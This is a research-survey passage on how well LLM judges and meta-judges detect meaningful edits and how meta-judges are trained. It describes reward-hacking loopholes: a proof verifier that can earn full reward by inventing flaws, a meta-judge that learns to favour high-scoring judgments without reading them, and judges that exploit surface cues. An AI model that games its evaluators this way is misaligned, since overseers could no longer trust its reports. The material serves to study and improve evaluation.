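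Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models at the time, scored below chance.

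## Do judges notice a small edit that should change the verdict?

Judges often don't notice a small edit that should change their verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific statements and recorded whether seven judges changed their verdicts. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference. When an edit made a claim stronger than its evidence, which should have changed the verdict, they changed it only 31.9% of the time. For other kinds of error, judges range from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

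### Edits that flip the label

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on an ordinary test set, but edited examples can expose the shortcut by changing the label and leaving the shortcut in place. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. A simple classifier that counts words, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the rewritten ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with good reviews and "horror" with bad ones. Both words predict the label in ordinary data, but the editors had no reason to change them when reversing a review's verdict.

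A model that uses only cues the editor leaves alone gives the same answer before and after the edit. If there are two labels and the edit flips the correct one, the model is right on exactly one of the two versions, so an accuracy of 80% on the originals becomes 20% on the edited versions. The word counter's 51% suggests that it used a mixture of real and accidental cues.

In another task, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 69.0% of the original pairs right. After people rewrote the first sentence to change the label, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, less than half of what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. Adding rewritten examples to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy in both tasks, and CPA later applied a similar idea to judges.

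Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned such edits into a general testing method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts take a test item and make one or more small changes that usually alter the correct label. The resulting group is a *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it gets every item in the group right. Across ten data sets, strong models of the time scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the model passed 39.0% of the groups. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so greater difficulty explains little of the models' drop.

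Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model mishandles cases near the original item, but a model that passes may still mishandle other nearby cases, because nobody can test every possible edit.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Most robustness tests for judges use edits that should *not* matter. They reformat an answer, pad it or swap the order of two answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues argue that a good judge must also change its verdict when the correct verdict changes. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on an item x, and T(x) is the item after an edit, the two measures are:

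- *Invariance*, S: the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged.
- *Sensitivity*, R: the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), over edits that change the correct verdict.

A judge that calls every answer acceptable has S = 1 and R = 0, so it would pass any test of consistency while ignoring what the answers say. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, so a single combined score doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a judge with a perfect S can have any value of R.

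R is equally uninformative without S. If a judge changes its verdict on 30% of the edits that matter and 30% of those that don't, it isn't responding to the difference between them. Neither R nor S measures whether the verdicts are right. A judge that rejects a careful claim and accepts an exaggerated version of it still raises R.

A judge can also trade one measure for the other, since a stricter standard for changing a verdict raises S and lowers R. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

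### Stretching a scientific claim

Each test item was a sentence that claimed only what its evidence supported, and an edit made it claim more. Scope edits widen what the claim covers, and strength edits make it more confident. In one of the paper's examples, a method "may improve performance in this basin". A scope edit changes "this basin" to "all basins", and a strength edit changes "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves".

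The study covered four domains. One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the judges came from other families. Three people, who weren't told which sentence was the original, then independently decided for each of the 478 pairs whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of pairs. At least two of the three confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overclaim.

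Human labels mattered here because models have the weakness that the study measures. An earlier version kept an edit only if a checking model judged that it made the claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but judging it unimportant. A test filtered this way would contain only edits that a model can notice, which would make every judge look better.

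Annotators disagreed too often about two of the five types of harmless edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, so Chen and colleagues dropped them. The remaining 96 edits changed formatting, formality or word order. Length is one of the best-known influences on judges, so without the longer edits, the reported S probably makes the judges look better than they are.

| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
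| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

Even the most sensitive judge missed more than two in five of the edits that mattered. But all seven are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of 2026 may do much better. The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. The two judges with the lowest R have the highest S, so a looser cut-off might have raised their sensitivity, and GLM-4.7-Flash's grades provided only two usable cut-offs.

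The next table shows how often the judges changed their verdict after each type of edit.

| Edit | Kind | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| Removed condition | Strength | 0.379 |
| One observation restated as a standing property | Scope | 0.358 |
| Wider population | Scope | 0.299 |
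| Added intensifier | Strength | 0.235 |
| Removed hedge | Strength | 0.210 |
| Different word order | Harmless | 0.084 |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 0.053 |
| Different formatting | Harmless | 0.029 |

Each type of edit that should change the verdict did so more often than any harmless type, so the judges did respond to meaning, but not often enough. They changed their verdict on 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits than to strength edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003.

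Chen and colleagues predicted this difference before running the study, reasoning that deleting a hedge or a condition leaves nothing on the page to notice. The results by type don't fit that explanation well. Deleting a condition changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits did, while adding "substantially", which leaves a new word to notice, changed almost as few as deleting a hedge. Each type had only 20 to 54 items, so the order within the table is uncertain.

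### Predicting the labels from surface form

Chen and colleagues suggest that standard tests had not revealed judges' low sensitivity because a judge can get many of the labels right without assessing quality. To check this, they trained simple predictors on five public test sets. One predictor used only an answer's length, another used counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short runs of characters. None was given the question. On the four test sets that contain pairs, the predictors had to pick which of two answers was labeled better.

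| Test | Source of the labels | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Each answer's role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Each answer's role in the pair | 54.7% |

The result for MT-Bench is the most serious. People agree with each other on only about 80% of its pairs, which leaves a judge about 13 points of room to improve on the surface predictor. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict than labels that depend on how an answer was made. They can't say whether their theory is incomplete or people strongly prefer longer answers.

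RewardBench shows how a control for length can fail. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen answer is the longer one in 40.3% of its pairs, so always picking the shorter answer gets 59.7% right. They also describe the test as requiring the chosen answer to be no longer than the rejected one, which their own count contradicts. According to the benchmark's documentation, Lambert and colleagues picked two models for one subset of 95 prompts because their answers had similar average lengths (1,790 and 1,774 characters). Matching averages doesn't balance the lengths within each pair, and it doesn't affect the other subsets.

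Surface form was least useful on *RM-Bench*, where the same model generally wrote both answers. The audit used 3,981 of the benchmark's pairs, about three per prompt, so it probably compared right and wrong answers in matching styles. That would leave few surface differences for a predictor to use.

The opposite extreme is a collection of scientific text that some of the same researchers had built. One procedure produced the preferred texts and another produced the rejected ones, and the label recorded only which procedure was used. The surface predictors got 99.6% of those pairs right. A judge could score almost perfectly on such a test by recognising the procedure, even if it could not assess the claims.

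Many tests for judges have a milder form of this problem. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), many of the chosen answers come from large proprietary models, while most of the rejected ones come from smaller models. The rejected answers are also more often short. Better models write better answers, so the labels may well be correct, but a judge could get many of them right by recognising a large model's style.

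An ordinary judge could gain less from surface form than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues fitted the predictors to each test's own labels. When they fitted a predictor to one test set and applied it to another, it did much worse (kappa of 0.11 and 0.16 in the only two cases with compatible labels). An untuned judge benefits only if its existing biases match the test. The risk is greater for a judge trained on pairs made in the same way as the test pairs, as the Self-Taught Evaluator partly was. The character runs are also long enough to contain short words, so the predictor that uses them has some access to content.

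Small edits remove most of these surface differences but can leave other traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Detecting the rewriting did not help predict sentiment in their data, because rewritten reviews were positive as often as negative. In a test where the edited answer is always the worse one, a judge could score well by detecting the editing. Measuring S as well as R protects against this, because a judge that reacts to any sign of editing will also change its verdict after harmless edits.

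### Invented facts, omissions and wrong doses

Judges that often miss overclaiming may still catch other errors. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write correct explanations for 2,092 questions and then copies with a planted error. The error was an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most of these types.

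Some judges even did well on overclaims. Claude Haiku 4.5, which missed 44% of the edits in Chen and colleagues' study, picked the right answer in 96.1% of overclaim pairs, although these pairs came from a subset on which at least one judge had made a mistake. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues showed the two answers side by side, which makes a missing hedge easier to spot, while Chen and colleagues had judges grade sentences.

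For a harder test, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rework both answers in 139 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, correctly judged 80.8% of the pairs with invented facts but only 36.7% of those with omissions. GPT-4o-mini did better on omissions, with 51.7% correct, than on invented facts, with 26.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o-mini must have actively preferred many of the answers with invented facts, perhaps because the extra detail made them look better informed. The omission figures are rough because there were only 30 such pairs, but the results still show that a developer can't tell from an overall score which errors a judge will miss.

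A judge's instructions can also cause it to miss factual errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one clinical error in each of a set of medical answers and changed nothing else. A judge scored both versions against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The judge did best on HealthBench, where clinicians write the rubrics. With ties counted as half a win, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

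Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least, probably because no criterion mentioned the number. Yet the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of ties on hard cases rose from 3.6% to 39%. If a rubric only checks whether the answer recommends the right drug, a judge may give full marks to an answer with a hundredfold overdose, even if it would recognise the overdose when asked about it.

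They also tried checking each claim against search results. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals. But the checker isn't ready to replace the rubric, because it may be flagging many correct claims too.

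### Answers with the opposite meaning

Judges can miss even a rewrite of the whole answer that should change the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that builds tests for a particular judge. In its label-flip test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric or deserves the opposite label, while keeping the topic and structure. On answers from FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, four judges gave the new correct verdict 50.0% of the time on average, ranging from 30% to 70%. On HarmBench, which tests for harmful content, the average was 63.3%.

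A judge that never changed its verdict would be right about a flipped answer exactly when it had been wrong about the original, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. On FORTRESS, the judges averaged between 72.5% and 82.5% on answers where only the spacing or indentation had changed. Adding the 50.0% for flipped answers gives 122.5% to 132.5%, so the judges responded to some of the reversals but missed many. Each test had only about ten answers, too few for a more precise conclusion.

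*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a larger scale, but with only one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 493 medical conversations, another model wrote one answer that met a given criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave the two answers the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of cases. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. The model that wrote the answers and reversed criteria was also small, so its errors may explain some of the failures.

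They also found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. Together with the failed reversals, this suggests that the judge often based its verdict on whether a criterion is usually met. The classifier result alone doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

The Judge Reliability Harness can also edit records of an AI agent's work. Dev and colleagues had a model insert violations into 16 records. Three of the four judges each caught 14, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, caught 11. When the edits brought the agent's behaviour into line with the rubric, Opus 4.5 recognised 15 of the 16, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 12. These scores are much better than those for the flipped answers, possibly because people had hand-corrected 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations.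 On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the reviewers had accepted the model's rewrites unchanged.

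## How are models trained to judge judgments?

Developers usually train these models on pairs of judgments of the same answer, one better and one worse. In most methods, the worse judgment is the one with the wrong verdict, so a model can learn to reject it by working out the correct verdict itself, without reading the reasons. A few methods also label the reasons, which takes more work but prevents the model from relying on the verdict alone.

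Some of these methods produce a separate meta-judge. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train only a judge. Because DPO treats the model's own probabilities as scores, a judge trained this way also implicitly scores judgments. In both cases, what the model learns depends on the worse judgment in each pair.

### What each kind of negative lets a meta-judge ignore

Suppose a meta-judge scores judgments of the answer "90 °C" as aM + bV + cR. Let M be 1 if the judgment is about that answer, V be 1 if its verdict is right, and R be 1 if its reasons are sound, and let each be 0 otherwise. A good judgment scores a + b + c, and a worse one scores lower by the weight of each condition it fails.

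| Worse judgment | Gap | What is enough to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| About another answer, with a verdict that happens to be right | a + c | Comparing topics |
| Wrong verdict, supported by mistaken reasons | b + c | Answering the question and comparing verdicts |
| Right verdict, invented reason | c | Checking the reason |

A meta-judge with a = b = 6 and c = 0 gets every pair of the first two kinds right but has a gap of zero on the third. As with the temperature checker, training on more pairs it already gets right won't fix this.

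A meta-judge that only compares its own verdict with the first judge's is a second judge. It can still be useful if it is more accurate than the first judge or makes different mistakes. But if both models put the boiling point of water at 90 °C, the meta-judge will approve the first judge's error. It also never checks the first judge's reasons.

When the negative in a pair has invented reasons, both judgments still have the right verdict, so a model trained only on such pairs could ignore verdicts. Sun and colleagues' soundness score showed this weakness, catching most fabricated evidence but almost no flipped verdicts. A meta-judge therefore needs both wrong verdicts and wrong reasons among its negatives.

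Right verdicts with bad reasons may be common. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* reports that on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, only 19% of a model's correct answers had valid reasons. That figure is for answers, not judgments, but a judge choosing between two answers can guess correctly as easily as a model answering yes or no. If the rate were the same for judgments, labeling them by their verdicts alone would approve more than four unsound judgments for every sound one.

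### Pairing judgments by their verdicts

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J from pairs of answers with human preference labels. Before this training, the model (Qwen2-7B-Instruct) wrote eight judgments of each pair. Judgments that agreed with the label counted as better, and those that disagreed or named no preferred answer counted as worse. A judgment that names no preferred answer is an easy negative, because a simple program could reject it.

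The eight judgments often all agree, which leaves no pair to contrast. Ye and colleagues therefore also tell the model which answer is better and ask it to explain why. They do this once with the correct hint and once with the wrong one, so they always get a pair. This lets them include answers that the model always misjudges, which the Self-Taught Evaluator's filter discards.

A model that knows the desired verdict from a hint can make up reasons to fit it. This makes the negative fairly hard, because it is a fluent defence of the wrong answer. The drawback is that the better judgment may also be a rationalisation, and it goes into the training data as an example to follow.

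The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels in three subjects.

| Judge | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained only to imitate correct judgments | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Trained on pairs, without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Reward model trained on the same labels | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |

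Training models to imitate correct judgments hardly helped. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" and its reverse can both be correct for different pairs of answers. Imitation teaches a model the wording these judgments share, while contrasting two judgments of the same pair also teaches it which one applies.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the reasons given by five versions of Con-J, trained on 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgments. It rated how correct the reasons were and whether their tone fitted the verdict. As the verdicts became more accurate, the reasons became more correct, but their tone fitted the verdicts less well. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because the labels cover only the verdict, so the verdicts improve faster than the reasons.

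In one of their examples, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line. They build 350 metres a day for three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two. The first answer is 700 metres, because of a subtraction error, and the second is the correct 475. Con-J prefers the second, and its labelling rule classes this as a good judgment even though Con-J describes the first answer as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentions the mistake.

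Training on reasons still helped somewhat, even though the reasons were unlabelled. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues planted a shortcut in the mathematics data by rewriting the better answers in a chattier style and the worse ones in a more formal style, and then reversed the styles in the test. Once more than 20% of the training data had the shortcut, a version of Con-J trained to give only verdicts did significantly worse than one trained to give reasons as well. A similar experiment with longer answers had the same result once the share passed 33%. On ordinary test data, the two versions did about equally well.

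Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues used a similar rule for judgments that score a single answer from 1 to 5 in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (2024). Their judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes ten judgments of each answer. They paired judgments whose score matched the known score, as the better ones, with judgments whose score didn't. They trained the judge with DPO on judgments of 5,000 answers, and then on judgments of another 500.

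The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Its correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench, a test with detailed criteria for each task, rose from 0.49 to 0.52. Trivedi and colleagues also asked three people to compare the reasons that different judges gave. These people preferred the new judge's reasons to those of the judge it started from in 55% of cases, which is not far above an even split, and to those of a judge trained only on its own correct judgments in 69%. The 62% win rate in the paper's abstract appears to be the average of these two figures.

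Most of the new judge's gain on RewardBench didn't depend on written reasons. When both judges gave only a score, the new one got 0.74 on the benchmark and the old one got 0.69. On BiGGen Bench, the new judge was better only when it wrote its reasons first. So training on the pairs improved its verdicts a good deal, but the effect on its reasons is less clear.

### A model that compares its own judgments

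Con-J and Self-Rationalization both need known labels. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a meta-judge. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes the answers, judges them and judges those judgments. It was first trained briefly on human-ranked answers so that it could act as a judge.

In each of four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times on a scale of 0 to 5. The average scores determine which answers to prefer in training. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues then pick the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. They build a pair of judgments of that answer in four steps.

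1. The model compares every two of the 11 judgments, with the scoring rules in view, and says which is more accurate. It makes each comparison twice, with the judgments in either order.
2. Each win gets a weight to correct for position. If judgments shown first win W₁ comparisons in total and those shown second win W₂, a win in first place counts W₂ / (W₁ + W₂) and a win in second place counts W₁ / (W₁ + W₂).
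3. Each judgment m gets a score ε_m, like a chess player's Elo rating. The scores are the ones that maximise the sum of B_mn · log σ(ε_m − ε_n) over all pairs, where B_mn is the weighted number of wins of m over n. This is the Bradley–Terry model again.
4. The highest-scoring judgment becomes the better one and the lowest-scoring becomes the worse. The meta-judge tends to favour long judgments, so Wu and colleagues drop pairs in which the better judgment exceeds a length limit.

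When both comparisons produce a winner, swapping the order already removes the position bias, and the position weights only change how much a draw counts. A judgment that wins in both orders gets a total of 1 whatever the weights are. If the judgment shown first wins both times, both judgments get the same credit, which makes a draw.

The model's answers clearly improved. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same procedure without a meta-judge. Better judging may not explain all of this gap. Wu and colleagues stopped training on pairs of judgments after the second round, but the gap was only 0.6 points after the third and widened in the fourth.

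The evidence that the model became a better judge is weak. On 170 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the model's judgments matched the labels 56.0% of the time at the start and 57.4% at the end (guessing would score 50%). The version without a meta-judge ended at 53.0%. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost four points. On a second measure, in which GPT-4 checked the model's own choice of best and worst answer, the version with a meta-judge ended at 64.5% and the version without one at 64.4%.

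This may be because the meta-judge learned to prefer judgments that gave higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the one with the higher score won 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. When two judgments gave the same score, the one shown first won 87.8% of comparisons, which means that at least three quarters of those pairs ended in a draw. Nearly all the information in the ratings therefore came from pairs with different scores, where the meta-judge almost always picked the judgment with the higher score.

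A meta-judge can pick the judgment with the higher score without reading either one. The answers selected for training make this easy because their scores vary widely, so they are hard to judge but their judgments are easy to tell apart by score. The shared weights probably made this worse, since training the judge to write judgments that give high scores may also have strengthened the meta-judge's preference for them. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

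Trivedi and colleagues found the same bias in a different model. They had their judge rate its own judgments and built pairs from the ratings. Training on these pairs worked less well than training on pairs based on known scores, because the model favoured judgments with higher scores. A small model seems to label judgments poorly when it has no labels to work from.

### Grading each point in a critique

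*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs critiques without using their verdicts. Four models each critique the same answer in a list of points, each naming one flaw. GPT-4 sorts every point from the four lists into one of seven quality categories and writes a summary that keeps the good points. People gave each category a severity from 1 to 5, and a critique's total severity measures how flawed the critique is. Two critiques become a pair if their totals differ by more than 5.

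These critiques contain only the separate points, so a model that has solved the task itself can't tell them apart by comparing verdicts. But it could still use other shortcuts, such as favouring critiques that make few points, which give GPT-4 little to mark down. It could also learn to recognise the style of the summary, which always gets a total of zero and so can only be the better critique.

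Lan and colleagues were more worried about GPT-4's mistakes. To catch these mistakes, they had four small models use each critique to revise the answer, 32 times in all, and kept a pair of critiques only if the one rated better led to better revisions on average. This filter also works against critiques that make too few points, since those give the models little to revise.

Lan and colleagues then trained a reward model on 19,700 pairs and used it to improve a critic by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 rated the critic's output at 5.71 out of 10 before this training and 6.07 after. Without the filter, the rating dropped to 4.84, so the harm from mislabelled pairs outweighed the benefit from correct ones. They didn't try other severity gaps, so their results don't show whether pairs closer in severity would have been better or worse.

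### Checking that the reported errors exist

The strongest case for labelling reasons comes from mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its errors and gives it a score. The score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

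R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its output has the right format.

The verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score, even if it can't find the real error and invents one instead.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model to predict the grades. This meta-verifier checks whether each reported error exists and whether the errors justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, then multiplies the verifier's reward:

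R = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

The table shows the rewards for a proof with a fatal flaw, if the meta-verifier follows its instructions perfectly.

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, reports the real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, reports one real flaw and one invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, reports only invented flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
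| Score 1, reports no flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is surprising because the meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. It checks only for false alarms, so only R_score penalizes missed errors. For a proof with a minor error, inventing a flaw used to earn 1 and now earns 0, while reporting no flaw earns 0.5, so a verifier that can't find the error does better by reporting no flaw.

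This division of labour also keeps the meta-verifier's task manageable. Its instructions say that it need not solve the problem, and Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported error is easier than finding one from scratch. A meta-judge has that advantage only if it reads the verifier's reasons. The instructions alone might not ensure that it does, but the training labels help much more, because two analyses with the same correct score can get different grades. The negatives are also natural errors, since the verifier was not asked to write bad analyses.

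On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the gain could come from analyses with flaws that the meta-verifier misses. Grades from mathematicians would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give any for this comparison.

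Shao and colleagues later used the meta-verifier to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a perfect score of 1. Doubtful cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with those of experts. The process fails when every analysis misses an error, because the flawed proof then enters the training data labelled as perfect.

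### Reasons that a rule can check

A meta-verifier is another model that can be fooled, and *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using one for judgments of images. Its verifier decides whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the mistake as the reason for the verdict. The reward for the reason is the area where this box overlaps a box marking the mistake's known location, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the verifier correctly rejects an image but draws the box in the wrong place, its reason is wrong, and this reward falls gradually as the box moves away from the mistake.

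Zhang and colleagues compared boxes with written explanations, which a small language model checked against a reference. On ViVerBench, a test of such verifiers, one verifier scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and another scored 0.671 and 0.670. Boxes therefore only match text in accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they "beat" it. The real advantage of boxes is speed, because calculating a reward took 0.02 milliseconds with boxes and 20 with explanations.

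A box also contains less information than an explanation. If an image shows a red car where the description asks for a blue one, a verifier that misidentifies the error as the wrong number of doors will draw the same box and earn the same reward as one that identifies the wrong color.

Zhang and colleagues also tested another way to combine the two rewards. Usually, the verifier is rewarded for its reason only if its verdict is right. If it gets the verdict right with probability p, the training signal for reasons is multiplied by p on average and becomes noisier. They therefore copied all the mismatched images into a separate task, in which the verifier only has to locate the mistake. This raised the two verifiers' scores from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680.

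These gains are small. The untrained verifiers scored 0.650 and 0.654, and the published comparisons don't include a verifier given the same extra training on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding reasons. DeepSeekMath-V2 also multiplies its rewards, so the same argument should apply to it, but less strongly, because a score that is off by half a point still earns half the reward.

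### Do harder negative judgments help?

Trivedi and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained one judge on pairs whose scores differed by at least one point and another on pairs whose scores differed by at least two. A judgment that is two points off should be easier to reject.

| Pairs used in training | RewardBench | BiGGen Bench, correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.49 |
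| Scores at least one point apart | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Scores at least two points apart | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The easier negatives did better on both tests, and adding the closer pairs made the judge worse on BiGGen Bench than using no pairs. This is evidence against only one kind of harder negative, the kind with a small score gap. Whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 is often a matter of opinion, so many of the closer pairs may be mislabelled. Pang and colleagues' results for chatbots, where small rating gaps also did worse, have the same weakness. The score gap also doesn't measure how good a judgment's reasons are, since a judgment that is two points off can still be well argued.

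No one has tested any of the methods in this section by training the same meta-judge on different kinds of worse judgment while keeping everything else the same. Silva and colleagues, who surveyed meta-judging in January 2026, describe the research as sparse. The case for harder negative judgments therefore rests mainly on the argument about what a meta-judge can ignore and on evidence from models that judge answers.

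The clearest lesson from that evidence was to avoid off-topic negatives, which the methods here already do because both judgments in a pair are about the same answer. The step from negatives with wrong verdicts to negatives with wrong reasons still needs testing. The closest evidence comes from *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, in which an answer verifier became significantly better at telling valid reasons from flawed ones after training on solutions with valid reasons.

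A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could train three meta-judges, one on wrong verdicts, one on fabricated evidence, and one on easy negatives. Sun and colleagues' method of damaging judgments could produce the first two kinds from the same set of good judgments, and judgments written for other answers could serve as the easy negatives. Each meta-judge could then grade real judgments like the one about the soldiers, where the verdict is right but the judge has missed the mistake.

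## How can a judge of judgments be tested?

We can test a meta-judge by giving it judgments whose reasons people have already checked and seeing which ones it approves. Many tests instead label a judgment by its verdict alone, so a meta-judge can pass without reading the reasons. Training on such labels has the same weakness.

Models often reach the right verdict with inadequate reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning behind one weak pairing's correct rejections. Depending on the set-up, they called 30% to 75% of these rejections "lucky", because the models hadn't done the work that would justify them.

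### Picking correct verdicts from a mixed pool

In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. A single model wrote both answers in each pair, and a program can check which is right. GPT-4o-mini reached the right verdict on 61.71% of the pairs. Meta-judges then scored each judgment from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues kept the judgments that scored above 4.5. They measured precision, the share of kept judgments with the right verdict, so a meta-judge that approved every judgment would have a precision of 61.71%.

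If a share b of the pool is correct, and the meta-judge approves a share t of the correct judgments and a share f of the wrong ones, its precision is

P = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Solving this for t/f gives the last column of the table, which shows how many times as likely the meta-judge is to approve a correct judgment as a wrong one.

| Judge | Meta-judge | Precision | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 61.71% | 1 |
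| GPT-4o-mini | The same model | 68.89% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voting | 77.26% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 50.29% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same model | 51.76% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 67.77% | 2.1 |

The two voting models reached 77.26% precision, 15.55 points above the raw judgments. GPT-4o separated right judgments from wrong ones about as well, but its precision was only 67.77%, mainly because it started from a worse pool. Precision therefore means little without the base rate. The small Llama model was almost useless for checking its own judgments.

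The wording of the question also mattered. When Claude had to call each judgment either correct or wrong, the judgments it called correct were right 61.58% of the time, no better than the raw pool.

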